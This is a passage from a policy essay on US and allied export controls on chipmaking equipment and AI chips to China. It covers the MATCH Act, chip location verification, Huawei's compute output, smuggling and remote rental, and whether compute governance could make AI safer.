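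The Biden administration went much further in October 2022. It restricted sales of equipment to any fab in China that made advanced chips and barred Americans from supporting such fabs without a licence. It did this before its allies had agreed to do the same, although Barbe and Hunt had recommended getting their agreement first. Japan followed in 2023 by requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment, and the Netherlands by limiting exports of some DUV lithography machines.

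The Commerce Department updated its export controls every year until December 2024 but made no substantive change between then and June 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Allied rules were still looser than American ones. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA could not service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, could.

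Chinese fabs could also still buy some immersion DUV machines. CNAS explained in December 2025 that they use these for multipatterning, in which a fab prints a single layer in several steps to get finer lines than the machine could print in one. Multipatterning is slow and expensive and ruins many more chips, but it brings Chinese fabs close to the leading edge. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) estimates that China has several hundred DUV machines, enough to make millions of advanced chips in 2026. Hunt asked Congress in 2021 for a policy of refusing licences for all immersion machines by default, which would have prevented much of this if the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to it.

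### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

In July 2025 CSET compared Chinese firms' shares of the world equipment market in 2019 and 2024. The results are close to what a reader of the 2021 report would expect.

| Equipment | Change in China's share, 2019-2024 (percentage points) | China's share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing simple chips (linear and discrete) | +24 | 69% |
| Dry stripping | +17 | 35% |
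| Dry etching | +9 | 11% |
| Physical vapour deposition | +9 | 10% |
| Chemical vapour deposition | +6 | 7% |
| Atomic layer deposition | no gain | under 1% |
| Lithography | almost none | about 4% at most |

Chinese firms gained most in tools that are relatively easy to make. They also made progress in etching and in machines that deposit films on wafers, but not in atomic layer deposition, the most precise deposition method. In lithography, ASML and its Japanese rivals had 96 percent of the market. China's main lithography company, SMEE, had only 4 percent of sales even in i-line machines, which fabs use for legacy chips. CSET's 2026 update shows a similar pattern, with further gains in etching and deposition, and also gains in ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties.

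Market shares are an imperfect test of the forecast. They reflect past sales and are weak evidence of the best machine a firm can build, and CSET's data leave out tools that a company makes only for its own use. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level advanced chips require, though probably slower than foreign ones and too few in number. If this is right, the sales figures understate China's progress in those two fields. Both sources describe China as far behind in lithography.

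CSET's figures are shares of world sales. Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, so their share of the Chinese market is larger. Estimates of that share for 2025 range from 23 to 35 percent, a gap that differences in definition could explain. Expensive imported lithography machines lower the Chinese share of spending but hardly affect the Chinese share of machines bought. The share is also higher if an estimate includes testing tools, where Chinese firms are strong, or leaves out foreign-owned fabs in China, which have less reason to buy Chinese machines. Two estimates can therefore show a trend only if they use the same definition.

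### Did the controls speed up substitution?

Some critics say the controls have helped Chinese toolmakers. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that unilateral American restrictions "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to replace American machines, because Chinese fabs no longer trusted American suppliers. CSET also believes the controls almost certainly increased demand for Chinese tools.

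*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also from CSIS, disputes this. China's main equipment makers had state support well before the controls of October 2022. AMEC received an investment from the national chip fund in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in 2021. China also made its greatest progress in kinds of equipment that no export control covered.

The early subsidies show that the Chinese government wanted its own equipment industry regardless of American policy, but not that Chinese fabs would have bought the machines. The 2021 report identified a lack of willing customers as one of the industry's main problems, and this seems to have changed after the controls. For example, China's share of the world market for machines that polish wafers flat rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, nearly all of it due to Hwatsing. SMIC and other large Chinese chipmakers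 now use Hwatsing's machines and help improve them. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the controls played a part.

Chinese firms' faster progress in uncontrolled equipment is also weaker evidence than it appears. Governments mostly control the machines that China finds hardest to make, so we would expect this pattern even if the controls had greatly increased Chinese firms' efforts.

The controls therefore probably sped up substitution, mainly in tools that Chinese firms were already close to making. This hurts American toolmakers' sales more than it hurts Hunt's strategy, because a fab needs every kind of machine and China still cannot replace foreign lithography. The strategy would be much weaker if the same pressure led Chinese firms to build a competitive immersion lithography machine.

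### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress want to close the remaining gaps by law. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would first require the Commerce and State departments to list the equipment and components that China cannot yet make in sufficient quantity and quality. Chinese production would count as sufficient only if it met 75 percent of demand from China and the few other countries that the bill treats as adversaries. The machines would also have to be good enough that chipmakers elsewhere would willingly choose them over the market leader's. The list would include all immersion DUV machines regardless of these tests.

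The United States would have 150 days from the bill's passage to persuade each allied supplier country to stop selling the listed items to China, with an exception for existing foreign-owned fabs there. Allies would also have to block exports to advanced Chinese fabs and stop servicing machines in them. If an ally did not comply, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself on that country's equipment. It could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, and only for an ally that was taking concrete steps to comply. It could lift the American controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones.

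The bill adopts two of Hunt's 2021 proposals by covering all immersion machines and covering components, including any that foreign firms might sell to Chinese toolmakers. But it would enforce them by the method that he and Barbe advised against in 2022. It also tries to prevent firms from escaping the rule by removing American technology from their products. The controls could reach any foreign product that has any American content, or that contains a chip presumed to come from a production line that uses American technology. An allied toolmaker would find it very difficult to remove all such content and chips, but it would also have more reason to try.

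The bill's sponsors argue that the current system is easy to evade and unfair. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Baumgartner's office, Senator Pete Ricketts calls it a "patchwork" of restrictions on particular companies, which China evades through front companies. He also says American firms face stricter rules than their foreign competitors. According to ChinaTalk, servicing machines in China can bring in up to a quarter of an allied company's income.

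The ban on servicing could have the largest effect. Lithography and etching machines need constant maintenance, and some experts told ChinaTalk that China's would stop working within a year without it. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ local engineers in China, who could go on repairing the machines for a new employer. Spare parts would be harder to get, particularly the lasers in DUV machines, which wear out. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply them, and unauthorised sellers of parts are common. The ban's effect would also depend heavily on how strictly the US government enforced the law against the allied firms that make the lasers.

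The Dutch government objects above all to the bill's reach beyond American borders. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster.

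Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls had no leakage. But the bill's sponsors also object to sales and servicing that European rules permit, so better enforcement would not satisfy them.

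ASML could also come under pressure from China. In April 2026 the Chinese government issued regulations allowing it to take countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. An allied company that obeyed the American law might therefore face penalties in China.

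Allies have refused to comply before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and the administration withdrew the order within months. In June ChinaTalk judged a similar revolt less likely this time, because the United States had been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years and the dispute affected the profits of a few firms rather than Europe's energy supply. The European reaction since then makes that judgement look somewhat optimistic.

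The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill in April, and Congress has since linked it to the annual defence budget. A vote is due in mid-December 2026. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) puts the chance of defeat at almost zero as long as the two remain linked. The Dutch parliament has written to Congress asking it to reconsider. On December 4, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten would also appeal to Congress directly.

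## What does his work imply for governing AI through computing power?

Building the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of advanced chips, and only fabs with advanced chipmaking equipment can make those chips. Whoever controls the equipment can therefore influence who builds advanced AI. Hunt made only part of this argument, which is central to compute governance, the attempt to influence who can build or run advanced AI through the chips and data centres it needs.

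Hunt proposed export controls to Congress that rely on chipmakers' need for manufacturing equipment. He and his co-authors wanted China to remain dependent on imported chips so that exporters could refuse to sell to buyers who threaten human rights or security.

Later writers connect the number of chips to the ability of AI models. The research group Epoch AI writes that chips and equipment "determine how much compute each side can field". The Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that selling China more chips would help its AI companies catch up with the leading American models.

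These aims require different controls. An exporter that wants to refuse particular buyers has to know who they are and what they will do with the chips, while one that wants to hold back a whole country's AI has to limit the total number of chips it gets. Equipment controls alone achieve neither aim, because China could import the chips it cannot make. Since 2022 the United States has therefore also restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips.

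The United States has since loosened its restrictions on chip exports to China by allowing sales of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. CFR calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing capacity than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Supporters of the sales hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, but Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, see no sign that the sales have changed China's push to make its own. If they are right, the equipment controls sustain the dependence Hunt wanted to preserve, and chip sales do little to prolong it.

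### Secure chips and chip tracking

In his testimony, Hunt also proposed adding security features to AI chips. He noted that chips specialised for machine learning lacked some security features of general-purpose processors, and asked the government to fund "secure enclaves or other security guarantees" for the specialised chips. A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that runs a program in isolation, so that even the operator of the computer cannot read or alter it. The enclave can also produce a signed record of which program it ran.

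Hunt cites *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and others about how AI developers could prove claims about their systems. With an enclave, for example, a company could show a customer that it had run only the promised program on the customer's data. Hunt presented the idea as a research priority for American intelligence agencies, other parts of government, and businesses. He did not connect it with export controls.

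CSET's 2026 work on AI chips instead aims to find smuggled ones. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the study with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They judged five kinds of location check by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification passed.

In the ping-based method, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond proves that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. The server must also verify that the reply comes from the right chip and not from another machine nearby.

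The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still recommend some inspections to follow up on suspicious results. Pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so they can usually show which country a chip is in but not which building. Nvidia plans to require location checks from foreign companies that rent out its chips, but has not given a start date.

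Unlike an enclave, which protects a chip's users from theft and tampering, a location check protects the exporting country from dishonest buyers. It can also help honest buyers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that chip owners could use the check to prove they had not diverted their chips, which would make it easier to comply with export rules.

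Congress may require such checks. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and negotiators are considering it for the same defence bill as the MATCH Act. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. That mechanism could be "periodic" inspection, but Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random, because a buyer who knows the date can move the evidence. The department could avoid this problem by choosing pings, which it can repeat at any time.

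A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats checks on location, users and uses as separate tasks. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and a location check would show the chips where they should be.

### How much computing capacity China can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC makes most of the new ones. Epoch AI compared Huawei's output with Nvidia's by converting both into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated processing power. The H100 went on sale in 2022.

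| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| 2026 output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Transistors per square millimetre, 2026 process | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei's output of computing capacity in 2026 will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Its best chip has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100. This comparison probably overstates Huawei's performance, because its software uses the hardware less efficiently. But other Chinese companies also make AI chips, so China's total output is larger than Huawei's.

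Transistor density figures support Hunt's argument that chip production depends on equipment. Without EUV machines, SMIC probably can't make chips denser than the 5-nanometre class before the end of the decade, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to build its own EUV machines until after 2030.

But Huawei's tightest limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM chips that feed data to the processor, rather than lithography. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM, half will use slower memory, and the rest will use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled in. These companies had bought more than 10 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024.

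Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much processing power from each gigabyte, for a total advantage of nearly 200 times. By 2028 Chinese memory makers should narrow the HBM gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's better chips should then get 9 times as much processing power from each gigabyte, which would keep its total advantage at about 100 times. Lithography will therefore matter more as China's memory supply grows.

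China's data centres show the same shortage. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) examines one of the largest, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units on satellite images to estimate how much power each building could use, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the site's total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

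The estimate is uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. It also compares two sites rather than two countries. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese data centres that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

A July report is hard to reconcile with this. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese AI company Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. Horinger was using 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, so a full gigawatt at the same efficiency would power about six times as many. But the report also describes Z.ai's chips as being in clusters of 10,000, and Huawei could not easily fill such a site, so most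 of it is probably still empty or idle.

Electricity is a much smaller problem for China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States. Meanwhile, Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it cannot meet demand at home.

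### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese AI models trail American ones by far less than one would expect from the 25-fold gap in new computing capacity. Everlyn and colleagues place Chinese companies "at the frontier of the global model race", naming the recent models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. This is somewhat generous, since CFR assumes in its case for strict controls that the leading American models are ahead.

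The number of chips a country makes is a poor guide to how capable its best AI model is, though a better guide to how widely it can use AI. This is partly because a company needs only some of the country's chips to train a model, and can use more efficient methods to get the same ability from less computing. A chip shortage has more effect on how many experiments researchers can run and how many customers a company can serve than on the ability of the best model.

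Chinese companies can also train on American chips. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei has since made progress. In June 2026, a Huawei-led team said it had used 1,000 Huawei chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines an existing model and usually needs much less computing power than the original training, so this does not show that Huawei's chips could have trained the model from scratch.

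A stronger example would be the one-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Meituan says it trained on 50,000 Chinese chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

Smuggling adds to the supply. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each was as powerful as an H100, together they would have more than five times Horinger's capacity. The true number is very uncertain because researchers have to infer it from the schemes investigators have caught. Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and any of the three can divert them. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced some of the routes through universities and Southeast Asian countries.

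Renting chips abroad may matter even more. Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres will amount to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. The 2026 figure is slightly more than the computing capacity of all the chips Huawei will make that year. Neither equipment controls nor location checks would stop this, so a government would have to regulate the companies that rent out the chips.

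Distillation can narrow the gap in ability between AI models without adding any chips. A company sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which copies some of the stronger model's skills without repeating all the computing that produced them. Chip controls do not prevent this, because the company can get the answers without more chips. Distillation is more useful for following a leader than for overtaking one, and the company still needs chips to train and run the copy.

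American chips also help Chinese models reach foreign customers. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that these models can spread through the data centres that give America its lead in computing.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that chips are not a permanent chokepoint and that any single control will be circumvented, citing efficient methods, weak enforcement and smuggling. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Chinese companies have got around the controls well enough to build strong models but have not made up the shortage of computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

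### Does denying chips make AI safer?

Hunt's case for controls rests on security and human rights and does not depend on making AI safer. Advocates of compute governance who hope it will make AI safer face the objection that denying chips to a rival changes who builds advanced AI but not how carefully they build it. American companies could use their lead to move faster instead of testing more, and a Chinese company with fewer chips might cut its safety work to keep up.

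One reply is that firms with fewer competitors are under less pressure to hurry. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a mathematical model by the political scientist Wioletta Dziuda and colleagues. In the model, as more firms enter the race, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety, and harmful outcomes become more likely. If export controls kept some firms out of the race, the others could be more careful.

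So far the controls have not done this. Chinese companies are still competing, and the controls do not reduce competition among American ones. It is also unclear how much the Chinese government is taking part in the race, if at all. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers do not aim to build artificial general intelligence.

A better reply is that control over chips could help governments enforce safety rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests, for example, that chips could limit how many others they connect to, which would make it harder to assemble a large training cluster without permission. Location checks could help inspectors find clusters that a company had not declared. But governments would first have to agree on the rules, then apply them to their own companies as well as to China's.
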